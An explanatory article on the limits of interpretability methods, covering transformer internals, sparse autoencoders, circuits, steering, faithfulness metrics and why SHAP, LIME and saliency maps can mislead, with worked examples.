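# Limitations of post-hoc and mechanistic interpretability methods in practice

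## What interpretability methods do

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain why a neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers design a training process that adjusts the weights over many examples, rather than setting them by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces. Good test results don't show how a network computes its answers, because two networks can give the same answers on a test but compute them differently, and the difference may only show on cases outside the test.

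Some researchers build models that a person can follow from the start, such as small decision trees. Another example is the concept bottleneck model, a network that must compute its output through a list of concepts people wrote in advance. A lending model of this kind might first estimate "stable income" and "high existing debt", then compute its decision from those estimates alone. Accuracy suffers when the list leaves out something that matters. Post-hoc methods take a finished model that was not built to be explainable and compute an explanation of its outputs, usually for one decision at a time. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations by which a network produces its behaviour, often to explain how it handles a whole class of problems.

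Post-hoc and mechanistic work overlap, since most mechanistic studies also analyze a model that has already been trained. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an analysis as mechanistic if it examines a network's internals and supports its causal claims by intervening on those internals. By that test, detecting information inside a network counts as mechanistic only once someone uses the finding to change what the network does.

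### How a transformer turns text into an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed the sentence with "Austin".

Like nearly all current language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, keeping one vector per token position. Google's open model Gemma-3-12B has 48 layers.

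Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both add their result to the vector already there instead of replacing it. If x stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the vectors that leave it are

x + Attention(x) + MLP(x + Attention(x))

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus one contribution from every attention block and every MLP so far, and much mechanistic work consists of separating these contributions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats.

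An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each head into a unit that determines which positions to read from and a unit that determines what to copy. For each position, the head computes a weight for every position up to that point, then adds in transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, in proportion to the weights. The last token of the Dallas sentence is "is", which has nothing to do with Texas, so attention has to bring in any information about Dallas that the model needs at that position.

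An MLP layer consists of neurons, each with two lists of weights. A neuron multiplies each entry of the incoming vector by the matching weight in its first list, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, which yields a single number. The layer then multiplies the neuron's second list by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. Many recent models add a gate to this design. The numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, whether in a neuron or in the residual stream, are called activations.

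### Concepts, features and superposition

Anyone with the weights can compute all of these numbers and still not know why the model answered "Austin". Even very small networks can be opaque. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, with a method based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect.

A single coordinate of the residual stream has no meaning of its own. An engineer could rotate the axes of that space and adjust the surrounding weight matrices to match, and the network would behave identically although every coordinate had changed. Neurons inside an MLP layer, by contrast, are distinct units, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Many neurons still stand for more than one thing, although researchers had hoped each would stand for just one. *Encoding and Propagation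 of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of neuron 1929 in the image classifier ResNet50, which is highly active both for pictures of lipstick and for pictures of wild boars.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to two or more unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and it need not have a name in any human language. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that researchers take to represent one concept. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity both predict the concept and affect what the model does with it.

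The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. For example, a layer with only two neurons could represent three concepts by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. The first neuron would then register 1 for concept A and −0.5 for each of B and C, and the second would register 0 for A, 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C, so neither neuron would correspond to a single concept. Because the directions overlap, a measurement along B's direction would give −0.5 instead of zero when only A is present. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and these errors stay small as long as few concepts are present at once.

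Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Polysemantic neurons can also still be useful units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the open model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. The model kept almost all of its preference for the correct form when about 200 neurons ran normally and all the others were held at their average values.

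### The families of methods

**Feature attribution** takes a model, an input and an output, and returns a score for each part of the input. Well-known methods include SHAP, LIME and saliency maps, which measure how sharply the output would change if each input changed slightly. ("Feature" here means an input feature, not a direction in activation space.) For the Dallas sentence, feature attribution would score each token, probably giving high scores to "capital" and "Dallas". Texas would get no score because the word is not in the sentence.

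A **probe** is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes a model's activations as input and predicts a chosen property. To test whether a layer encodes that a city is in Texas, for example, a researcher could collect activations from sentences about cities in many states, label each with its state, and train the probe to name the state. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, but the model may not use it. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) applied a related technique to lending. It derived a direction for race from contrasting prompts and measured how strongly the activations of the open model Mistral v0.3 aligned with it. When the applicant's university was Howard (a historically Black institution) or Brigham Young, the alignment peaked at the university's name.

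Unlike a probe, a **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) does not require someone to choose a property in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary while leaving most of the entries at zero. Given one activation vector, it outputs a short list of dictionary entries with a strength for each. The entries are unlabeled, so a person or a language model reads the passages on which an entry is most active and proposes a label. On the Dallas sentence, one would hope to find entries for Texas and for state capitals.

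A **circuit** is a part of the network that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Methods for finding circuits take a model and one or more prompts and return a graph of components and the influences between them. Lindsey and colleagues trained a relative of the SAE, with 30 million features, to stand in for the MLP neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and traced which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", made the answer "Austin" more likely. The model also used a shortcut that skipped the Texas step. The team estimated that graphs of this kind gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

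Arora and colleagues later put the same kind of question to a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using plain neurons. Their automatic search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the earlier categories. The match is striking because the model and units were different, but less so because the team chose the neurons for their descriptions.

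**Ablation and patching** test such a graph. Ablation removes an activation or sets it to its average, while patching replaces it with one from another input. Both measure how the output changes. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had identified from a sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". These results are much better evidence for an intermediate step than the graph alone.

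Activation patching sometimes ranks layers without clearly singling any out. *It's How You Ask* (2026) patched activations, one layer at a time, between 1,034 pairs of prompts that differed in gender-associated wording. The average shift in the output, measured as KL divergence (a distance between probability distributions), was 6.4 to 6.6 in the first eight layers and still 5.4 at layer 22.

**Steering** means changing a model's activations, usually by adding a direction to them, in order to change its behaviour. The inputs are a prompt, a direction and a strength, and the output is what the model then produces. Arora and colleagues scaled a single neuron up and down on 50 questions of the Dallas type. In most of them, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

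Researchers have also used steering to study racial bias in lending. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, had Gemma-3-12B approve or deny 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications, identical within each pair except for a name associated with Black or with White Americans. The decisions showed no bias, but the average gap between the two groups' activations widened from layer to layer. When the researchers added multiples of that gap at certain middle layers, nearly all the tested decisions flipped. The effect was strong in one direction and weak in the other, and the asymmetry was reversed in another model, Qwen2.5. They tried strengths of up to forty times the average gap, so the experiment shows that this information can change a decision, but not that it does in ordinary use. However, they also found that bias against applicants with Black-associated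 names could appear without steering, when a second language model revised the prompt step by step without openly asking for it.

An **activation verbaliser** is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It takes an activation, sometimes with a question attached, and returns text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one together with a second model that has to rebuild the original activation from the description alone, so training rewards descriptions for the information they carry. For the Dallas sentence, a verbaliser might return a few lines about Texas and its capital. It might also get details wrong. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the descriptions sometimes named a king whom the text never mentioned. Even a correct mention of Texas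 would prove little by itself about what the activation contains, because a language model that can work out the prompt can supply "Texas" from its own knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that existing tests of verbalisers have this weakness, and that a model can pass them using the transcript alone.

### What a user of an explanation needs to know

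Each method gives a different kind of answer about the same sentence, and anyone who wants to rely on an answer needs to know whether it is true of the model. Lindsey and colleagues' graph describes their substitute network, and only the interventions give evidence that it also describes Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also matters whether an explanation uses the right units, since one team described how a model gets from Dallas to Austin in terms of dictionary features, and another, studying a different model, used neurons. If more than one description can fit the same model, the reader also needs to know whether the explanation given is the only one that does.

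Explanations can also take a lot of work to produce and understand. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons for one short question and say that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Most circuit methods, as Barez and colleagues note, explain a single token, but much of what people want explained spans many. Even a correct explanation that takes little work can fail to help anyone repair a fault, contest a refusal or do anything else they could not have done by simpler means.

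Lenders and safety testers often need to show that a problem is absent. Tripathy and Buckmann's steering experiments had already shown a racial difference in their mortgage model, but when they searched the model with sparse autoencoders, they could not trace the difference to any specific features.

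## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model does, and plausible to the extent that it seems reasonable to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confused the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

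An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would put more trust in the answers with highlighted words and so make better decisions, although the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Expert approval isn't evidence either, since anyone who could check an explanation against the model's reasoning would already understand the model.

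In real data, the explanation that agrees better with human judgment is not always the more faithful one. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. It scored tokens using a classifier's attention weights and using LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the text. Attention agreed better with the human marks on five of the seven datasets, but on all seven, deleting the tokens that LIME ranked highest reduced the classifier's confidence more than deleting those that attention ranked highest.

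### Stability and simplicity

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes little. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers who use stability to test faithfulness assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. This assumption can fail, because a lending model might apply one rule below a certain income and another above it. A faithful explanation would then have to change abruptly at that income.

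In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) measured instability as the largest change in an explanation within a small distance of the input. An explanation that assigns the same scores to every input is perfectly stable by this measure, but worthless. However, when the team averaged explanations over nearby inputs, in most cases they became both more stable and more accurate about the model.

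Yeh and colleagues suggest that stability is one kind of simplicity. More often, people call an explanation simple if it is short or easy to follow, but a short explanation can be false. Conversely, a complete printout of a model's weights is entirely accurate but doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model refused a loan. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that shortening a description is not enough to make it an explanation, since a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

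Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that looking for counterexamples was unproductive because researchers would always find one. They called instead for judging faithfulness by degree, which requires a way to measure it. A method could then be faithful enough for one task or region of inputs but not for another.

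### Three measures that can disagree

Let s(x) be the score a model gives its answer on input x, for example a probability. Yeh and colleagues' measure, infidelity, applies to feature attributions. Suppose an attribution φ gives each input feature a number, and someone changes the input by subtracting a list of amounts I. The attribution then predicts that the score will fall by φ·I, which means multiplying each amount by the matching number and adding up the results. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

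infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

A lower infidelity score is better. The evaluator chooses which changes to average over, and that choice largely determines which method scores best. For very small changes to one feature at a time, Yeh and colleagues proved that the best explanation approaches the plain gradient. If the evaluator sets features to zero one by one, the best explanation is occlusion, which scores each feature by the effect of removing it. If the evaluator instead zeroes random subsets of features, drawn from a particular distribution, the best explanation is the Shapley value, on which SHAP is based.

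DeYoung and colleagues' two measures apply to a rationale R, a set of tokens singled out as the basis for the answer:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the model is almost as confident with the rationale alone as with the full input. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed.

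Now take an input of three tokens, A, B and C, and a model with these scores:

| Tokens present | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.95 |
| B and C | 0.95 |
| A and B | 0.75 |
| A | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 |

For the rationale {A}, sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20 and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. For {C}, sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. So {A} is better by sufficiency and {C} is better by comprehensiveness.

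Both results are correct. Token A alone supports the answer more strongly than C alone, but deleting A has no effect as long as B and C remain. Infidelity depends on which changes the evaluator makes to the input. If the evaluator deletes either A or C with equal probability, an attribution of 0 to A and 0.20 to C predicts both effects exactly and has an infidelity of 0. Swapping the two attributions gives an infidelity of 0.04.

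### What the definition leaves open

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals are possible between any two of these three measures. They constructed a model with four input features and three attributions for it, each of which was the best by a different measure. The model's score never falls when a feature is added, so the reversals do not depend on erratic behaviour.

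They conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that its usual definition leaves incomplete. To turn it into a test, an evaluator has to choose

- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs to set against the original;
- the assessment, meaning which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
- the aggregation, meaning how to combine the results of all the comparisons.

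Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison, measuring how much the model's score drops when the rationale is removed from the input. Infidelity makes many random changes to the input and averages the squared error across them. Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of features and measures how closely the drops in the score correlate with the sums of those features' attributions. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

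Shanklin and colleagues argue against two other explanations for the disagreement. The first is that researchers have different concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight measures use the same standard of accuracy, which is the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. The second is that the measures are imperfect instruments for one quantity. They reply that each rewritten measure reproduces the original exactly, so the measures must define different quantities.

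Shanklin and colleagues also have an argument that does not depend on the eight measures. A person who highlights token A could mean that the answer depends on A, or that A is enough to support the answer. Until someone specifies which, there is no definite claim to check. They think the purpose of the explanation should decide which meaning applies, and they apply this idea to the notices US lenders must send to rejected applicants.

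This last argument is more convincing. The reply about a shared standard is partly circular, because Shanklin and colleagues' framework only admits measures that assess a fixed model by its scores on chosen inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation has a different concept of faithfulness, and none of the eight measures assesses that match. Shanklin and colleagues mention this possibility and limit their conclusion to feature attributions and rationales.

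Others are more critical of the measures. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study in which Miró-Nicolau and others concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Even after an evaluator has completed the definition by making and defending all three choices, whether a measure is trustworthy depends mostly on how models react to altered inputs.

### Inputs the model never saw

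A film-review classifier is trained on whole reviews, but an evaluator computes sufficiency by giving it a few isolated words and comprehensiveness by giving it a review with words removed. In image tests, the evaluator covers pixels with grey, black or noise. These inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall either because the evidence is gone or because the model handles damaged input badly.

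Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought that this standard complaint needed a better argument. They point out that for any one trained model, replacing the tokens clearly caused the drop, because nothing else changed. The problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an evaluator "deletes" a word by replacing it with a mask token. Every deletion then produces the same input, which the model never saw in training. The model's response to that input depends largely on chance factors such as its random starting weights, and so does any explanation based on that response.

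Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far comprehensiveness scores can be manipulated. They trained a detector to recognize whether a text was a whole review, only the highlighted tokens, or a review with the highlighted tokens removed. Whole reviews went to the original classifier. For a review without its highlights, the system reported zero confidence in the original answer. This raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the highlights or the accuracy on whole reviews. Even random highlights scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the best method without the manipulation.

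Even when nobody is cheating, the result of a faithfulness test can depend on how the test is set up. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) studied the deletion test for images, which replaces pixels in order of their supposed importance and records how fast the model's score falls. They ran it on more than 15 attribution methods with the image classifier ResNet50, and the ranking of the methods depended heavily on what they replaced the pixels with.

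The same thing happens in a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Say one pixel has weight 2 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. Setting each to zero changes the score by 0.2 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each changes the score by 1 and 0.5 on average, so the first pixel matters more. Picard and colleagues proved that methods which take the pixel's value into account are optimal when pixels are set to zero, and methods based on the gradient alone are optimal when noise is added.

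A good filler for the deleted parts of an image would remove information without making the image look strange to the model, but the standard fillers that did better on one count did worse on the other. Most of them were not neutral, since the model confidently assigned a class to images made entirely of filler. A generative model can paint in something realistic, but this can leave the evidence in the picture. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, for example, the generator replaces the snow with more snow. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits the work that introduced a test called ROAD with finding that the shape of the hole can also reveal the class.

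Another option is to change the training. Hase and colleagues added copies of the training texts with most of the tokens removed, so that the models learned to deal with gaps. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and made the models much more robust to deletion. It also reduced the comprehensiveness scores of explanations found by random search on every dataset, by as much as 24 points out of 100, which suggests that part of the earlier scores came from the models' reaction to unfamiliar input. This remedy is available to a developer who is still training a model, but not to an auditor who has to explain a finished one. Hsia and colleagues similarly object to tests that retrain the model, because the retrained model is no longer the one people wanted to understand.

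Shanklin and colleagues could answer that the manipulated classifier does respond differently to damaged reviews, so the measure is correct about that and the evaluator has chosen the wrong comparisons. That is fair, but it leaves open which comparisons would be right, and Picard and colleagues found no standard filler that was right for images. An incomplete definition explains why two measures can disagree, but it doesn't make the score on either one informative.

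Comparing faithfulness scores between models or datasets is especially risky. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, added a fairness penalty to the training of a classifier for human rights cases. Its classification performance did not change, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. They interpret this as a loss of faithfulness, but the penalty may instead have changed how the classifier handles fragments of text, which would have the same effect on the scores. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026), the deletion scores of one explanation method had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 with the detector's confidence, so comparing these scores without accounting for confidence partly measures differences in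 confidence.

### Faithfulness to internal computation

All the measures described so far use only inputs and outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness, and want more from a mechanistic explanation. They define an explanation as explanatorily faithful over a range of data to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations there.

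The small transformer that learned clock arithmetic shows the difference between behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness. One possible explanation is that it adds the two numbers and subtracts the size of the clock if the sum is too large. This explanation is behaviourally faithful because it predicts the right answers, but it misdescribes the mechanism, since the network used Fourier transforms. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rule out this difference by assuming that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way.

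The idea therefore applies here too, and it covers the kind of faithfulness that Shanklin and colleagues left out. But it is just as incomplete, because someone has to decide how close the match must be, on which data, and by what measure of distance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and say that one can only interpret a network at a given precision and with a given definition of precision.

A verbal explanation also has no activations to compare with the network's. To test "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", a researcher must first decide which activations represent Texas, and could choose the wrong ones even if the explanation is right. A complete copy of the network would match every layer perfectly but explain nothing, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be compressed and understandable to people.

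Interventions such as ablation and patching can test the intermediate steps directly, but they raise the problem of unfamiliar inputs again, because the later layers may receive a combination of values that never occurs in ordinary use.

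## Why input-importance scores mislead

Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP define an input's influence differently, and people often use a score to draw conclusions about something it doesn't measure.

### Computing the scores

Let s(x) be a model's score for one answer given an image x, such as the probability that an X-ray shows arthritis. Gradient saliency computes the derivative ∂s/∂xᵢ for each pixel i, which is how fast the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and displays the results as a heat map. These derivatives only describe the effect of tiny changes. If the model is already almost certain, its score may be flat around the image, and the gradient will then be close to zero even for the pixels that made it certain. Integrated Gradients is a common remedy. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input r (often an all-black image) to x, then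 multiplies each pixel's average by xᵢ − rᵢ.

LIME doesn't need access to gradients. To explain a decision about a text, it makes many copies with random words removed and runs the model on each. It records every copy as a list z of ones and zeros for the words kept and removed, and then fits a linear formula to the model's scores. In the version that Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, describes, the coefficients φ minimize

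Σ π(z) · (s(z) − φ₀ − φ·z)² + α‖φ‖²

where the weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and the last term keeps the coefficients small. A word's coefficient is its score. Someone has to decide whether "removing" a word means deleting it or putting a mask token in its place, and Delaunay notes that this choice can significantly affect how faithful the scores are.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a group's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known. With n inputs, the score of input i is

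φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. This is the same as revealing the inputs one at a time in random order, noting how much the output changes when i is revealed, and averaging over all the orders. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP estimate the scores from a sample.

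### An input that copies another

A model usually can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP has to fill them in, and its formula doesn't specify how. Suppose a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, but uses only the first, so that f = x1. x2 is always a copy of x1. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both are 1 in the case to be explained.

One option is to fill in a missing input independently, by drawing it from its overall distribution and ignoring the inputs that are known. The other is to fill it in conditionally, using only values that occur together with the known inputs. The two options give these values of v(S):

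| Known inputs | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

With independent filling, revealing x1 raises the output by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and revealing x2 never changes the output, so x1 scores 0.5 and x2 scores 0. With conditional filling, whichever input comes first raises the output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first half the time, so each scores 0.25.

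Independent filling correctly shows which inputs the model uses, since changing x2 while leaving x1 alone would not change the output. But a person who knew only x2 could still predict the output perfectly, and conditional filling correctly reflects this. If x1 were a postcode and x2 the applicant's ethnic group, a programmer who wanted to know which column the model uses would need independent filling. An auditor who wanted to know whether decisions vary with ethnicity would learn more from conditional filling, but could not conclude from it that the model uses the ethnicity column.

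The uniqueness of Shapley values, which SHAP's defenders often cite, does not rule out the score of 0.25 for x2. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) lists four axioms that no other way of dividing the credit satisfies, one of which gives zero to an input that is disconnected from the output. But the axioms apply to v, and conditional filling makes v depend on x2 even though the model ignores it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes the general point that many Shapley values exist for one prediction despite the uniqueness result. Some researchers even retrain the model on every subset of inputs, which would also give 0.25 each in the example, since a model that could see only x2 would learn to use it.

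Independent filling has a drawback too, because computing v for x2 alone means running the model on x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, a combination that never occurs. This is harmless when the model is f = x1, but a trained network may respond arbitrarily to such inputs, as it may in deletion tests of faithfulness.

### Maps that survive the loss of the model

Early work on saliency maps relied heavily on whether the maps looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is weak evidence. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal when random weights replace the learned ones. The paper tested this on Inception v3, an image classifier, by randomizing its weights block by block from the output end to the input. It did the same with smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

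Randomizing the network's layers changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers were randomized. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no trained model.

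The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so the method does depend on the weights. But the outline of a bird stayed visible through several rounds of randomization, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, which had not changed. A person looking at the map could easily have mistaken it for an explanation of a working classifier.

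Another test used networks trained to memorize shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, although the labels were unrelated to the digits. Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses the image.

### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used input-importance methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news sentences, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked large patches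 similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But when Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) ranked single pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is to be expected because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two measure something closer to a contribution relative to a reference input. If a linear model has a large weight on an input that equals its reference value, the slope is large and the contribution is zero, so the scores differ even though both are correct.

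In a study by Krishna and colleagues, practitioners rarely settled conflicts between explanations by measuring which was more faithful. The 25 participants saw pairs of explanations for a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. When they saw a disagreement, they picked KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was offered and the gradient multiplied by the input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition, which amounts to choosing by plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

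*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. Practitioners would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model.

### Cues nobody thought to look for

Attribution is often used to catch a model relying on a spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They kept a model as "spurious" if adding the cue to other images changed its prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, and they also trained "normal"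 models that ignored the cues.

When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, the maps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, on a scale where two random images score close to zero. But maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, also scored from 0.41 to 0.81 against that ideal map across the three datasets. Guided Backpropagation was the best at finding the tag, but it also produced the most convincing false positives on the X-rays, as one might expect of a method that behaves like an edge detector. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

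The team also simulated a user who doesn't know about the cue and sees only ordinary images. They compared the maps of spurious and normal models on these images, reasoning that similar maps would give the user no warning. The evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests, because the maps did differ. On hand X-rays, every method except Guided Backpropagation had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which the paper classes as weak. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more hopeful, suggesting that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. However, an engineer with a single suspect model has no normal version to compare it with, and a difference helps only someone who can recognize it. In a study with 200 participants, people who had not been warned about the cue did not clearly reject the spurious models with any type of explanation.

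None of these models was built to deceive, but Krishna and colleagues also cite work showing that someone can deliberately build a model for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

### What the scores cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that part of the problem is mathematical. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

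Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one input changes within some distance of its current value. The theorem assumes that some of the reference inputs lie outside that range, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do. Any rule that uses only the scores to decide between "rises" and "falls" then satisfies

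specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the worst-case probability that the rule correctly classifies a falling model, and specificity is the worst-case probability that it correctly classifies a rising one. A coin flip that uses no information about the model reaches this limit.

For example, suppose a model's approval probability f depends only on income in thousands, the applicant's income is 50, and the reference income is 0. Completeness then requires the score for income to be f(50) − f(0). Model A's approval probability is 0.6 at both incomes but rises steeply around 50, so the score is 0 even though a small raise would help the applicant. Model B's approval probability is 0.1 at income 0 and flat at 0.6 around 50, so the score is 0.5 even though a small raise would have no effect. The general proof likewise keeps the model's behavior near the applicant fixed and changes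 the function further away to produce any desired score.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity without knowing more about the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) mistakenly describes it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

Real training might still produce networks for which the scores are informative. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores showed which direction to change an input in and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as chance.

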